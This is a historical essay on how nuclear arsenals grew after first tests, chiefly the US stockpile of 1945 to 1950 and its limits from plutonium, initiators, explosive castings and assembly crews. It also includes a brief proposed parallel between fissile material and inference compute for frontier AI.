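# Fissile material and the growth of nuclear arsenals after a first test, compared with computing power for frontier AI

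## From a first explosion to an arsenal: the quantities involved

A first nuclear test shows that a state can make a bomb, but not that it has another one. The material in the test device may have taken years to produce, and the plants that produced it may make only enough for one more bomb a year. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon can make at most about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The Nagasaki bomb contained roughly that much. Even the United States, which built the first bombs, had fewer than a dozen cores (the parts of bombs that contain the fissile material) in 1946, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to official releases cited in Norris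 (2013), *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Growth on that scale required reactors, enrichment plants and designs that used less material per bomb, as well as many other parts, crews and aircraft.

### Fissile material and how plants make it

Every nuclear explosive depends on a chain reaction: a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. Fissile material sustains this reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's technical definition, in *Fissile material*, covers any kind of atom that slow neutrons can split, including the rarely used uranium-233. Writers on arsenals usually use a more practical definition. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, defines fissile materials as those that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and lists plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the two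 common ones. In each of the bombs dropped on Japan, about one kilogram of material split and released as much energy as 18,000 tons of chemical explosive.

Neither material comes out of the ground ready for use. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which will not sustain the reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which will. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Regulators call uranium "highly enriched" from 20 percent upwards, though weapons typically use 90 percent or more. Enrichment is hard because the two kinds of uranium are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by only about one percent, so the plant has to sort them by weight many times over. Modern plants do this with fast-spinning centrifuges. A tonne of natural uranium holds only 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and no plant recovers all of it.

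Plutonium is made in a production reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, through a short-lived intermediate, into plutonium-239. A second plant must then separate the plutonium chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, using heavy shielding and remote handling. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), rates this separation as easier than enrichment because it separates two different elements rather than two isotopes of the same element. Still, a state needs both the reactor and the separation plant to produce plutonium for bombs.

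The amount of material a bomb needs depends on its design. In the table below, the Hiroshima figure is from historian Alex Wellerstein's *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025), and the other weapon figures are IPFM's estimates. The last two rows are planning amounts, which are compared in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025).

| | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
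|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | none | 64 kg, about 80 percent enriched |
| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | about 6 kg | none |
| Later single-stage weapon | 4–5 kg | or about 12 kg |
| Thermonuclear weapon of medium yield | 3–4 kg | and 15–25 kg |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planning amount | 8 kg | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| US Department of Energy planning amount | 4 kg | |

The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is the approximate amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, and it allows for losses in manufacture. Moore points out that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often read it that way. The figure also affects the agency's budget, because cutting it to 4 kilograms would require the agency to inspect about twice as often. An outside estimate that divides a country's plutonium by 8 kilograms will give half as many bombs as one that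 divides by 4, even if neither estimator has made a mistake.

### Test device, bomb, stockpile, force

The phrase "has the bomb" covers several achievements that can be years apart, though news reports tend to use it from the day of a country's first test.

A test device has to explode once, at a place and time its builders choose. A deliverable bomb has to survive storage and handling, fit the aircraft or missile that will carry it, and work at the target. A stockpile is the number of weapons a state holds at a given date, but sources differ on what to count. Besides its core, an early bomb needed a casing, explosives and an initiator, a small component with a limited life that supplied the neutrons to start the chain reaction. A historian who counts cores may therefore report a larger stockpile than one who counts complete sets of parts, even for the same country and date. A stockpile becomes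 a force only when the state also has aircraft or missiles to carry the weapons, crews who have practised, and procedures for getting the weapons out of storage and to the target.

India took a quarter of a century to go from a first explosion to an operational nuclear force. It exploded a device in 1974. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani dates its first actual weapons to 1989–90, and Kampani (2014), in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, found that India had no reliable means of delivering them until 1994–95 and did not make them militarily operational until 1999. During the last decade of that period, many foreign observers already considered India a nuclear power.

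Other countries moved much faster. In a note for the Atlantic Council, Kampani (2015) wrote that the first five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) took no more than two years to turn a test device into a weapon, while South Africa took eight, Pakistan ten and India fifteen. The first five then took about five months on average to make their weapons operational, and the later states nearly four years. Kampani attributes India's delay to secrecy, because officials who feared foreign pressure to give up the programme kept the armed forces at a distance from it. South Asian Voices' *Article Review* argues that this explanation is too simple, since it leaves out India's poverty and the sanctions that followed the 1974 test, and that it relies heavily on interviews with anonymous sources. Most of these criticisms concern the cause of the delay rather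 than its length, although some of the dates presumably come from the same interviews.

### The basic relation

The number of bombs that a state's fissile material would allow follows from a short formula:

bombs possible = (material produced − material spent or lost) ÷ material per bomb

In an example with invented numbers, a state's reactors have produced 100 kilograms of plutonium. A test used 10 kilograms and another 10 were lost in the workshops, leaving 80. If each bomb needs 8 kilograms, the state has enough plutonium for ten bombs.

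The state can get to twenty bombs by building more reactors and producing another 80 usable kilograms of plutonium, or by designing bombs that need only 4 kilograms each. If it does both, it has material for forty. The two methods work at different speeds because new reactors add only to future production, whereas a design that needs less plutonium applies to all the plutonium the state already owns, including the metal in its older bombs once workers have recast it.

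The results are bomb equivalents, meaning a quantity of fissile material divided by the amount that one bomb of a stated design needs. The choice of design greatly affects the result. IPFM estimated that Pakistan had produced 4.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2020 and used about 100 kilograms of it in its 1998 tests. The panel called the remaining 4 tonnes enough for about 160 weapons, or 25 kilograms each. At 12 kilograms each, the table's figure for a later design, the same material would be enough for more than 330.

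The amount of material a country removes from its stock can also matter, and tests do not always account for most of it. By 2021, India had removed an estimated 75 to 80 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium from its stock, more than a tenth of all it had made. About 50 kilograms went into the first fuel load of an experimental reactor, while the explosions of 1974 and 1998 used 25 to 30 kilograms.

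So far the formula accounts only for shortages of material. If the state with plutonium for ten bombs has one workshop that makes one initiator a month, and each initiator lasts six months, the state can never have more than six working initiators, and so never more than six complete bombs. More plutonium from another reactor would not raise that limit. Initiators are then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. A second workshop of the same size would raise the limit on initiators to twelve, and plutonium, with enough for only ten bombs, would become the binding constraint again.

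The input that limits an arsenal's growth can change from one year to the next. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the scarcity of fissile material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. This seems right for a state that has no bomb yet, and IPFM describes the difficulty of making the material as the main technical barrier to acquiring weapons. The claim is less certain for the number of bombs a state builds after its first. It doesn't fit the United States in 1946 and 1947 well, when the country had material for dozens of bombs but parts for only about a dozen. North Korea may be another exception. IPFM cites a 2021 estimate that the country had produced material for 40 to 50 weapons and assembled perhaps 10 to 20. This evidence is uncertain, because both numbers are guesses by outsiders and estimates of North Korea's enriched uranium alone ranged from 230 to 1,180 kilograms.

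A state may have fewer bombs than its material allows even when no other part is scarce. Its government may not want more, or may be saving the metal for a better design. The formula gives the maximum number of bombs, and how many a state actually builds depends partly on politics. Norris calls the American totals of the Cold War arbitrary and attributes much of the growth to rivalry between the army, navy and air force, each of which wanted its own nuclear weapons.

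### Stock, flow and the wait for a new plant

A state's stock of fissile material is what it has at a given date, and its flow is what its plants add each month or year. Old nuclear powers can maintain their arsenals from stock alone. France stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1996, so its flow is zero, but it still has about 6 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. At 4 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for 1,500 bombs. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), France has stated that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it recovered when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s.

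A state that has just carried out its first test is in the opposite position. It has almost no fissile material in stock, having just used some in the test, and the material for nearly every bomb it will own in the next few years must come from its existing plants. Deciding to build more plants does not change this for some time. A reactor takes years to build, the fuel must then spend time inside it, and a separation plant must extract the plutonium before it can be made into a bomb core. An enrichment plant needs no reactor, but it also takes a long time to build and adjust.

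Pakistan set out to acquire nuclear weapons in 1972 and is thought to have produced its first highly enriched uranium eleven years later, in 1983. Its first plutonium production reactor, begun in the 1990s, seems to have started up in 1998, and the first weapon-grade plutonium followed some two years later, in about 2000. Transport adds little to these intervals. In the American programme of 1945, Wellerstein finds a lag of about ten days between the separation of plutonium at Hanford, the production site in Washington State, and its arrival at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico.

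Another invented example shows how the wait affects an arsenal. A state makes enough material for four bombs a year and decides, the day after its first test, to double its plants. The new plants deliver their first material five years later. At that point the state has material for twenty bombs, the same as if it had not expanded, so anyone judging the decision then would think it had failed. After ten years it has enough for sixty bombs instead of forty.

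### The proposed parallel with AI

Discussions of artificial intelligence involve some comparable quantities. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model. Running it takes inference compute, the computing power used to operate a model rather than train it. In the proposed parallel, training a first frontier model corresponds to a first nuclear test, the chips available for inference to the stock of fissile material, and the computing power that each running copy needs to the material in each bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, who does not make the comparison with bombs, explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if a model needs a hundred times more inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The historian Niall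 Ferguson lists computing power for inference among the present constraints on the AI race in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that bombs and AI models both need finite physical inputs, but think the differences outweigh the similarities. One such difference, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, is that governments can physically keep enriched uranium from a rival far more easily than they can chips.

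## United States, 1945–1947: material for dozens of bombs, parts for about a dozen

By December 1946 American plants had produced about 269 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 43 bombs of the Nagasaki type, and about 1,100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for 17 of the Hiroshima type. The official stockpile count was nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen in mid-1947. The production figures are Wellerstein's reconstruction, and he took the plutonium figure from a barely legible graph. The stockpile figures come from a table in *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987), which draws on official histories. If both sets of figures are roughly right, something other than the supply of fissile material kept the arsenal small.

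By the end of 1946, the United States had used some of this material. The first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb together used about 12 kilograms of plutonium. Two bombs that the military exploded at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the Operation Crossroads tests, used another 12. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of uranium. That left enough plutonium for 39 bombs and enough uranium for 16.

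| | Plutonium produced, less explosions to date | Bombs possible at 6.2 kg each | Nuclear components in the stockpile | Sets of non-nuclear parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 90 kg | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Mid-1946 | 187 kg | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Mid-1947 | 278 kg (April) | 44 | 13 | more than 20 |

The first count in the official table is dated June 1945, before any bomb had exploded, but Cochran and colleagues presume it is for the end of that year.

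None of the bombs in these counts was a uranium bomb, although the country had more uranium than plutonium. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, kept improving after the war, and by the spring of 1946 they were producing about 70 kilograms a month, more than enough for one Hiroshima bomb. But the only weapon that could use this uranium was the Hiroshima design, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, calls that design extremely inefficient. The Nagasaki bomb worked by implosion, with explosives squeezing a ball of plutonium from all sides. In early 1947 the Commission's advisers were still urging the weapon designers at Los Alamos to find a way to use uranium in an implosion bomb. Until they did, most of the uranium added nothing to the arsenal.

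### How Wellerstein read the graph

Both sets of production figures come from the secret official history of the wartime bomb project, compiled for its head, General Leslie Groves. Officials guarded production rates more closely than almost anything else, because anyone who knew them could estimate the size of the arsenal. The government released the uranium graph on microfilm in 1977. The graph is legible but easy to misread, because it shows only the uranium-235 in each shipment, not the total weight of the metal. Wellerstein divided by the level of enrichment to get the total, so 1,041 kilograms of uranium-235 at 95 percent became 1,096 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

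The plutonium graph was harder. When the Department of Energy released part of the relevant volume in 2014, its reviewers had blanked out the whole graph. Wellerstein knew that different reviewers had made different decisions over the years, so he looked for other copies and found two, released in 1991, in a database of Hanford documents. Both are microfilm scans with no shades of grey from which to recover the lost detail. He could see two curves but couldn't tell what they measured.

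He inferred what the two curves show from their shapes. Neither curve falls, though monthly output did, so both had to be running totals. The later curve starts a month or two after the earlier one and then seems to repeat its values, at a thousandth of the scale, with a lag of 30 to 50 days. He guesses that the earlier curve shows tons of irradiated uranium going through the separation plant, and the later one kilograms of plutonium coming out. He took the scale from similar graphs in the same file and counted pixels, each worth about 1.2 kilograms. An error of a pixel or two hardly affects the total of 269 kilograms, but it matters a good deal for a month when Hanford made only ten.

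Two other records let Wellerstein check his curve. A Hanford document lists shipments of 36 kilograms in the first four months of 1947, and his curve gives 33. A Los Alamos inventory put the plutonium received by 29 August 1945 at 27.5 kilograms, while his curve shows about 33 at the end of that month. He attributes the difference mainly to the ten days or so that plutonium took to reach New Mexico. He also considered whether the curve might give the weight of a heavier plutonium compound instead of the pure metal, but wasn't convinced. Even if he was wrong about that and every figure should be a sixth lower, matching the gap in August 1945, the United States would still have had plutonium for 32 bombs at the end of 1946.

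He makes a small error in converting kilograms to bombs. He lists 22 bombs for January 1946, but his own figure of 121.8 kilograms would make fewer than 20. The entries for June and December 1946, which are the ones that matter for the comparison with the stockpile, are sound.

### Fewer than a dozen cores

Abrahamson writes in his history of the Army's first bomb-assembly unit that the United States had fewer than a dozen cores in 1946. That is hard to reconcile with the plutonium total. Eleven cores of 6.2 kilograms each would contain 68 kilograms of plutonium, not much more than a third of the amount Wellerstein's curve shows for the middle of that year.

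The curve is unlikely to be wrong by so much, and a rough calculation that doesn't use it supports the same conclusion. Los Alamos had 27.5 kilograms by the end of August 1945. In early 1947, when Hanford's output was near its postwar low, it was shipping about 9 kilograms a month. If it had shipped only that much in each of the ten months from September 1945 to June 1946, Los Alamos would have had about 105 kilograms left after subtracting what the 1945 explosions used, enough for 17 cores.

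So the metal probably existed, and most of it was not in cores. Abrahamson's figure fits the official count of nine nuclear components and may be the same count. It is less clear where the rest of the plutonium was. Transport accounts for very little of it, since ten days' output at 15 kilograms a month is 5 kilograms, less than one core. Los Alamos was still doing the final purification of the metal in temporary wartime buildings, after most of its well-known scientists had left, and may have been slow to turn the material into finished cores. It also had a reason to wait, because its designers were working on composite cores, which combined plutonium with uranium so that each core needed less plutonium. Metal already cast into the old design would have needed recasting.

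Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with numbers.

Hewlett and Duncan saw the classified files, but secrecy rules kept the specific figures for production and weapons out of their book.

### Explosive blocks and initiators

The Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, was a set of nested spheres. The initiator, a walnut-sized device of polonium and beryllium, sat at the centre. The plutonium surrounded it, followed by a heavy shell of natural uranium and two layers of shaped explosive blocks, 64 in all. The 32 outer blocks had to go off at the same instant to squeeze the plutonium evenly. In April 1947 General James McCormack, the Commission's new director of military application, reviewed weapon production and judged the explosive castings and the initiators to be the most critical items.

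Los Alamos had handed the casting of the explosive blocks to a Navy test station at Inyokern, in the California desert. The Navy had not designed the station for production, and acceptable castings came only after months of failures. Groves approved more buildings there in October 1946, but six months later construction had not started, and McCormack expected no extra output before April 1948. The first new blocks from Inyokern went successfully into an assembly on 25 April 1947.

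Initiators were a different problem because they wore out. The polonium in them has a half-life of about four months, so only about an eighth of it is left after a year. The Monsanto Chemical Company made them at Dayton, Ohio, in temporary facilities that had been adequate for the few the war required. The Commission gave its highest construction priority to a replacement plant at nearby Miamisburg, and in March 1947 it approved double shifts for the builders. But the plant's elaborate underground design was delaying the purchase of materials, and Los Alamos had to make initiators as an emergency measure, at the expense of its research.

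The stockpile grew very little while these shortages lasted. It gained four bombs in the year to June 1947, although Hanford made about 103 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 16 bombs, between June 1946 and April 1947. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, at least nine of the thirteen bombs of June 1947 were older Fat Man models that had been in the stockpile a year earlier. The rest were Mark IIIs, a new production model that used the new castings and entered the stockpile only in April.

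Castings can't have been the tightest shortage for long after that. By mid-1947 the country had more than 20 sets of non-nuclear parts but only 13 nuclear components, so the cores, or something that went with them, had become scarcer. The missing parts may well have been initiators, which sat inside the core. Officials may have counted a core as a nuclear component only if they had an initiator for it. This is a guess, since the official table doesn't define the term, but it would explain why the country counted only 13 nuclear components when it had plutonium for more than 40 bombs.

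### People who could put a bomb together

Norris Bradbury, who took over Los Alamos in 1945, later said, "We had lousy bombs." Nobody could assemble a Fat Man bomb in advance and store it. The batteries took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days, which meant removing the bomb's outer casing. The plutonium gave off enough heat to soften the nearest explosive within a few hours, so the core had to go in last, through a trap door in the sphere. Technicians also had to take the core apart periodically to check the initiator. In wartime, a team of scientific experts had needed about a week to assemble one bomb.

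After the war most of those experts went home. In August 1946 Bradbury wrote to Groves that the greatest weakness was the lack of an organisation that could assemble a bomb at short notice. In an emergency, he thought, Los Alamos could produce the missing parts faster than anyone could collect and train a crew. Bradbury was considering how soon the country could use a bomb in a crisis, whereas McCormack, who saw castings and initiators as the critical items, was considering how many bombs it could go on making.

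Groves had already begun to form a replacement group of soldiers. In July 1946 he sent Colonel Gilbert Dorland to Sandia Base, an old airfield near Albuquerque, and in August Dorland activated a special engineer battalion there. None of its young officers knew anything about atomic energy. Dorland split the work among nuclear, electrical and mechanical teams that could work at the same time, and had them practise until assembly took hours instead of days. By the end of the year, Abrahamson writes, they had assembled a Fat Man and loaded it on a bomber.

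In April 1947, officials gave different accounts of whether the country could assemble its bombs. Groves insisted that the battalion had been ready to assemble the explosive charges since 15 December, while the Atomic Energy Commission told the president that the training of military personnel was not complete. Both statements could be true, because one team had assembled one bomb at its home base, whereas a war would have required many teams working at unprepared airfields overseas. The Army did not rehearse that until November 1947, when Dorland's men flew the parts of six bombs and a portable assembly building to an airfield in Utah and assembled the bombs there. Bombers carried all six on simulated missions and dropped one, without its fissile core, to check that the explosives went off at the right height.

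The Crossroads tests at Bikini had also taken up scarce labour. The engineers at Sandia who were supposed to test components and build up a stock of parts spent much of 1946 preparing for the tests, and did not really start their intended work until January 1947. When the Commission's advisers visited that April, they found a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings in which technicians had been sorting through parts left over from the war.

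### The briefing of 3 April 1947

The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body, took over the bomb programme from the Army on 1 January 1947. Secrecy slowed its five commissioners, who needed three months to establish what they had inherited. When the Commission's scientific advisers asked about the stockpile in February, a commissioner recited the numbers, accurate to within 20 percent, after the staff had left the room and everyone had closed their notebooks.

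On 3 April the commissioners brought President Truman a short written report at the White House. They had written that "the present supply of atomic bombs is very small" but left blank the number of bombs with all their parts. David Lilienthal, the chairman, told Truman the number aloud. Historians have since put it at probably seven. Truman was visibly shocked, and Lilienthal thought he looked "grim and gray". Truman also read that none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and that the soldiers who were to replace them had not finished training.

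Seven is lower than either official count, perhaps because the counts used different definitions. The commissioners were counting bombs for which every necessary part was available, including a working initiator, and the first new castings did not go into an assembly until three weeks later. Subtracting the two bombs exploded at Bikini in July 1946 from the nine bombs of June 1946 also gives seven, but this may be a coincidence, because Norris and colleagues have at least nine older bombs still in the stockpile in June 1947.

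The rest of the report covered nearly everything that could limit an arsenal. The commissioners warned that the inventory of certain parts was dangerously small, the Hanford reactors were in a precarious state, the process for separating plutonium was wasteful, and uranium ore was in short supply. They also reported a need for tests and for a weapon that made better use of uranium-235. Before Lilienthal could explain what he proposed to do, an aide interrupted with news of a Senate vote on the commissioners' appointments. The discussion resumed on 16 April, when Truman read a second memorandum with the numbers left blank. He asked Lilienthal to fill them in and keep the paper in the Commission's files, because it was too sensitive for the White House's.

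### Why Hanford slowed down

Plutonium production peaked at about 21 kilograms a month in November 1945, ran at around 15 for much of 1946, and fell to about 9 by the first months of 1947. Walter Williams, the Commission's director of production, considered the 1947 rate a fraction of the wartime rate. By Wellerstein's figures, it was a fraction of the November 1945 peak, but that peak came three months after the war ended, and output in early 1947 was still higher than in July 1945.

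Each of Hanford's three reactors was a large block of graphite with aluminium tubes running through it, which held slugs of uranium and carried the cooling water. Sustained operation in 1945 had made the graphite swell, which bent the tubes. Unless engineers found a way to stop the swelling, all three reactors might become unusable within a few years. In March 1946 the Army shut down the oldest, the B reactor, and kept it on stand-by as insurance. The other two, D and F, ran at reduced power to make them last longer.

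The closure of B explains only part of the decline. Output had already fallen before March 1946, and it then held steady for several months before dropping again in September. Part of this delay is expected because the separation plant processed uranium that had left the reactors some time before. The power cuts at D and F presumably account for much of the rest of the decline, though Hewlett and Duncan don't date them. At roughly a kilogram per pixel, the curve is too coarse to separate these causes month by month.

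The reactors also made the polonium for the initiators. If all three had failed, the plutonium already in store would have lasted for thousands of years, but the initiators would have weakened within months, leaving the existing bombs unusable. This makes the Army's caution easier to understand. It gave up plutonium that it could not yet turn into bombs in exchange for a better chance of keeping at least one reactor running.

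Uranium supply was also a worry. The separation plants at Hanford recovered only the plutonium from the irradiated slugs and sent the uranium, nearly all of the metal, into underground tanks with the radioactive waste. Chemists had proposed a process called Redox that would recover both, but the Army had been reluctant to pay for research clearly meant for peacetime. Most of the ore came from a single mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. The Commission expected 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year to April 1948, and virtually all of it would go into production on arrival. Miners would exhaust most of the ore down to the 150-metre level during 1947, and the mine might then have to close for a year while its owners sank a new shaft.

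The United States did not get all of this ore. In July 1946 Britain, which had paid for half of it, secured half of the deliveries for April through December. Groves had argued that Britain had no immediate use for the ore and that American plants might have to shut down without it. In Belgium, the Communists had left the government and were free to attack its uranium sales. American diplomats had also heard that the state might nationalise the deposits.

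None of this seems to have reduced the number of bombs in 1946 or 1947, but ore and separation mattered for later production. The Commission wanted new reactors at Hanford, and its general manager, Carroll Wilson, saw little hope of fuelling them all without Redox. Groves opposed going beyond engineering studies until there was enough ore. Construction would in any case take at least two years, and the old reactors might not last that long, so the new ones might only replace them rather than add capacity.

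### Which shortage mattered when

In August 1945, the supply of fissile material limited how many bombs the United States could build. Los Alamos had received about 22 kilograms of plutonium by August 8, the day before the bombing of Nagasaki. The first test and the Nagasaki bomb used 12 kilograms, which left enough for one more bomb. Wellerstein estimates that the United States would not have had enough uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb until mid-September.

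This changed within a few months. By the end of 1945 the country had enough plutonium for 14 bombs but only two bombs in its stockpile. Scientists were leaving, and Groves had been putting off long-range plans until Congress passed a law on atomic energy. In January 1946 he stopped waiting and arranged for Monsanto to resume making components. No shortage of a single part explains so wide a gap, and during those months the lack of a decision probably limited the number of bombs as much as any physical shortage did.

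From then until April 1947, the supply of castings and initiators limited the number of complete bombs. The lack of trained crews was the main obstacle to having a bomb ready at short notice until at least December 1946, and probably to having one ready at an overseas base until the exercise of November 1947. Once good castings arrived, finished cores and their initiators became the scarce parts. Enriched uranium was plentiful throughout, but the United States had no design that could use it well.

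The count for mid-1948 supports this order of events. The stockpile then had 50 nuclear components, 37 more than a year earlier. In the old design, those 37 would have needed about 229 kilograms of plutonium, but at its early 1947 rate Hanford would have made only about 108 kilograms over those twelve months. Most of the increase must have come from plutonium already in store, or from composite cores that needed less of it. As the supply of parts caught up, that reserve shrank, and the number of bombs again depended on Hanford's plutonium output and the amount each core needed.

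## United States, 1948–1955: better designs, then more reactors and enrichment plants

The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 299 in 1950 and 2,422 in 1955. Until 1951 the growth came from better cores, stored plutonium, and reactors that the Atomic Energy Commission had inherited or ordered in 1947. The government ordered much larger plants after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, but these did not begin to contribute until 1952 or 1953, and the largest started too late to affect even the 1955 count.

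The stockpile figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the uranium figures come from its production history, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, released in 2006. The uranium figures cover metal enriched to 90 to 96 percent, the range that weapons used. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of chemical explosive.

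| Year | Weapons in stockpile | Built during year | Retired during year | Total yield, megatons | Weapon-grade uranium made, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 145 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 241 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 17 | 73 | 7.3 |
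| 1954 | 1,703 | 535 | 1 | 339 | 14.3 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 806 | 87 | 2,880 | 17.4 |

The stockpile totals are probably mid-year figures, since those for 1946 to 1948 match the older mid-year counts. Each total equals the previous year's total plus the weapons built minus the weapons retired, so the columns are at least consistent with one another. The department warned that it might revise the figures.

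By 1961 the total had reached 22,229. For later years, figures from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) show a peak of 31,255 in 1967, nearly thirteen times the 1955 total.

### Rival figures and what they count

The totals for 1945 to 1948 were already public in 1993, but outsiders had to estimate the later ones. In 1986 Norris and colleagues put the stockpile at 700 by 1950, more than twice the figure the government later released. A difference in definitions can't explain the gap, because the country had built only 443 bombs by mid-1950, including those already retired. The same article put the 1967 peak at just under 32,000, within 3 percent of the government's figure. An error of a few hundred warheads is a much smaller share of that total than of the 1950 one.

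Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 weapons for 1948, 235 for 1949 and 369 for 1950. Each figure, like Gartner's figures for 1945 to 1947, is the average of the official totals for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The series is therefore probably the official mid-year counts converted to end-of-year ones, rather than an independent estimate.

The official series leaves out retired weapons, even those not yet dismantled. Retired weapons include bombs that left the stockpile for conversion into a newer model, so the same plutonium can appear twice in the "built" column, first in the old bomb and then in its replacement. The NNSA's later figures include inactive warheads, which are stored at a depot without all their parts. The series therefore shows how many weapons the country owned, which is more than it could have used at short notice.

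### Less plutonium in each bomb

In April and May 1948 the Commission tested new bomb designs at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll, in the Sandstone series. The tests proved two improvements. The first was a composite core of plutonium and uranium, which finally made use of Oak Ridge's surplus uranium. The second, levitation, raised the yield by 75 percent for the same quantity of fissile material, according to Norris and colleagues.

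Composite cores had already entered the stockpile by the end of 1947, a few months before Sandstone, for use in the existing Mark III bomb. The Mark IV, which the Commission began to build in March 1949, used both improvements.

Officials later credited Sandstone with allowing the Commission to double its small stockpile. It is unclear what they were counting, but the claim makes more sense if they meant that the plutonium on hand would now make about twice as many bombs. The stockpile itself more than tripled in the year after the tests, from 50 to 170, so rising output and stored plutonium must also have contributed, along with the new cores. Sandstone can have had little to do with the earlier increase from 13 to 50, because the tests ended only weeks before the mid-1948 count.

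A 75 percent gain in yield also doesn't mean 75 percent more bombs, because designers can use the gain to get a bigger explosion from the same material or the same explosion from less. The Americans seem to have done some of both. The average yield per weapon rose from 20 kilotons in 1947 to 32 in 1950, not far below the 35 that a 75 percent improvement would produce. In 1951 it was 80 kilotons. Levitation alone could not have raised it that far, so some of the newer bombs presumably contained more fissile material, which left less for additional bombs.

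The first thermonuclear bombs, which got much of their energy from fusion, raised the average yield per weapon far more. Total yield rose more than eightfold between 1954 and 1955, while the number of weapons rose by 42 percent. According to Norris and colleagues, the United States produced two bomb types with yields of 10 to 20 megatons between October 1954 and November 1955. At those yields, about 130 to 250 of the more than 2,400 weapons in the stockpile would account for the entire increase in total yield.

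### More plutonium from Hanford

General Electric began operating Hanford in September 1946, when only two of the three reactors were running, both at reduced power. By the end of 1950 the site was producing plutonium at 299 percent of the 1946 rate with 67 percent more reactor facilities, according to Hanford Works' *Four years at Hanford* (1951).

The extra facilities were two reactors, H and DR, which the Commission had decided to build in 1947. H started up in October 1949 and DR in October 1950, bringing the number of reactors to five. If each reactor had kept producing at the 1946 rate, total output would have risen by only 67 percent. Output per reactor must therefore have risen by nearly 80 percent.

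Much of that gain came from repairs and better operation. Engineers learned to anneal the graphite, heating it to undo radiation damage, and developed a uranium slug that remained stable under irradiation. They also ran the reactors at higher power and improved the chemical separation. The plant's managers calculated that without these changes, the government would have had to build another $225.4 million worth of facilities to get the same amount of plutonium by the end of 1950.

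This was the plant's own account, but a separate calculation gives a similar output. A reactor's plutonium production is roughly proportional to the heat it releases. von Hippel (2011), in *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*, found that the first eight Hanford reactors made about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* lists a design power of 250 megawatts for each of the three wartime reactors. At full design power, the three together would have made about 20.5 kilograms a month, close to the November 1945 peak of 21 kilograms in Wellerstein's curve.

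The five reactors operating in late 1950 had a combined design power of 1,400 megawatts, enough to make about 38 kilograms of plutonium a month. Wellerstein's figures imply an average of about 14 kilograms a month in 1946, and 299 percent of that is about 42 kilograms. To make that much, the reactors would have had to run somewhat above their design power, which fits the plant's report of higher operating levels.

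### How much was design and how much was output

Between mid-1947 and mid-1950 the stockpile grew 23-fold, from 13 weapons to 299. The amount of plutonium the country had, the share of it in bombs, and the amount each bomb needed all changed over those years, and a rough calculation can separate their effects.

Wellerstein's figures imply that the United States had about 296 kilograms of plutonium in mid-1947. Thirteen bombs of the old type, at 6.2 kilograms each, would have contained about 81 kilograms, or 27 percent of that. If monthly output rose steadily from 9 kilograms in mid-1947 to 42 at the end of 1950, Hanford would have made about 830 kilograms in the three years to mid-1950, bringing the total to about 1,130. If none of this was used in tests or lost, and all of it was in the 299 bombs, the average bomb would have contained 3.8 kilograms.

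| | Mid-1947 | Mid-1950 | Effect on number of bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium available | 296 kg | 1,130 kg | × 3.8 |
| Share of it in bombs | 27% | 100% | × 3.7 |
| Plutonium per bomb | 6.2 kg | 3.8 kg | × 1.6 |
| Bombs | 13 | 299 | × 23 |

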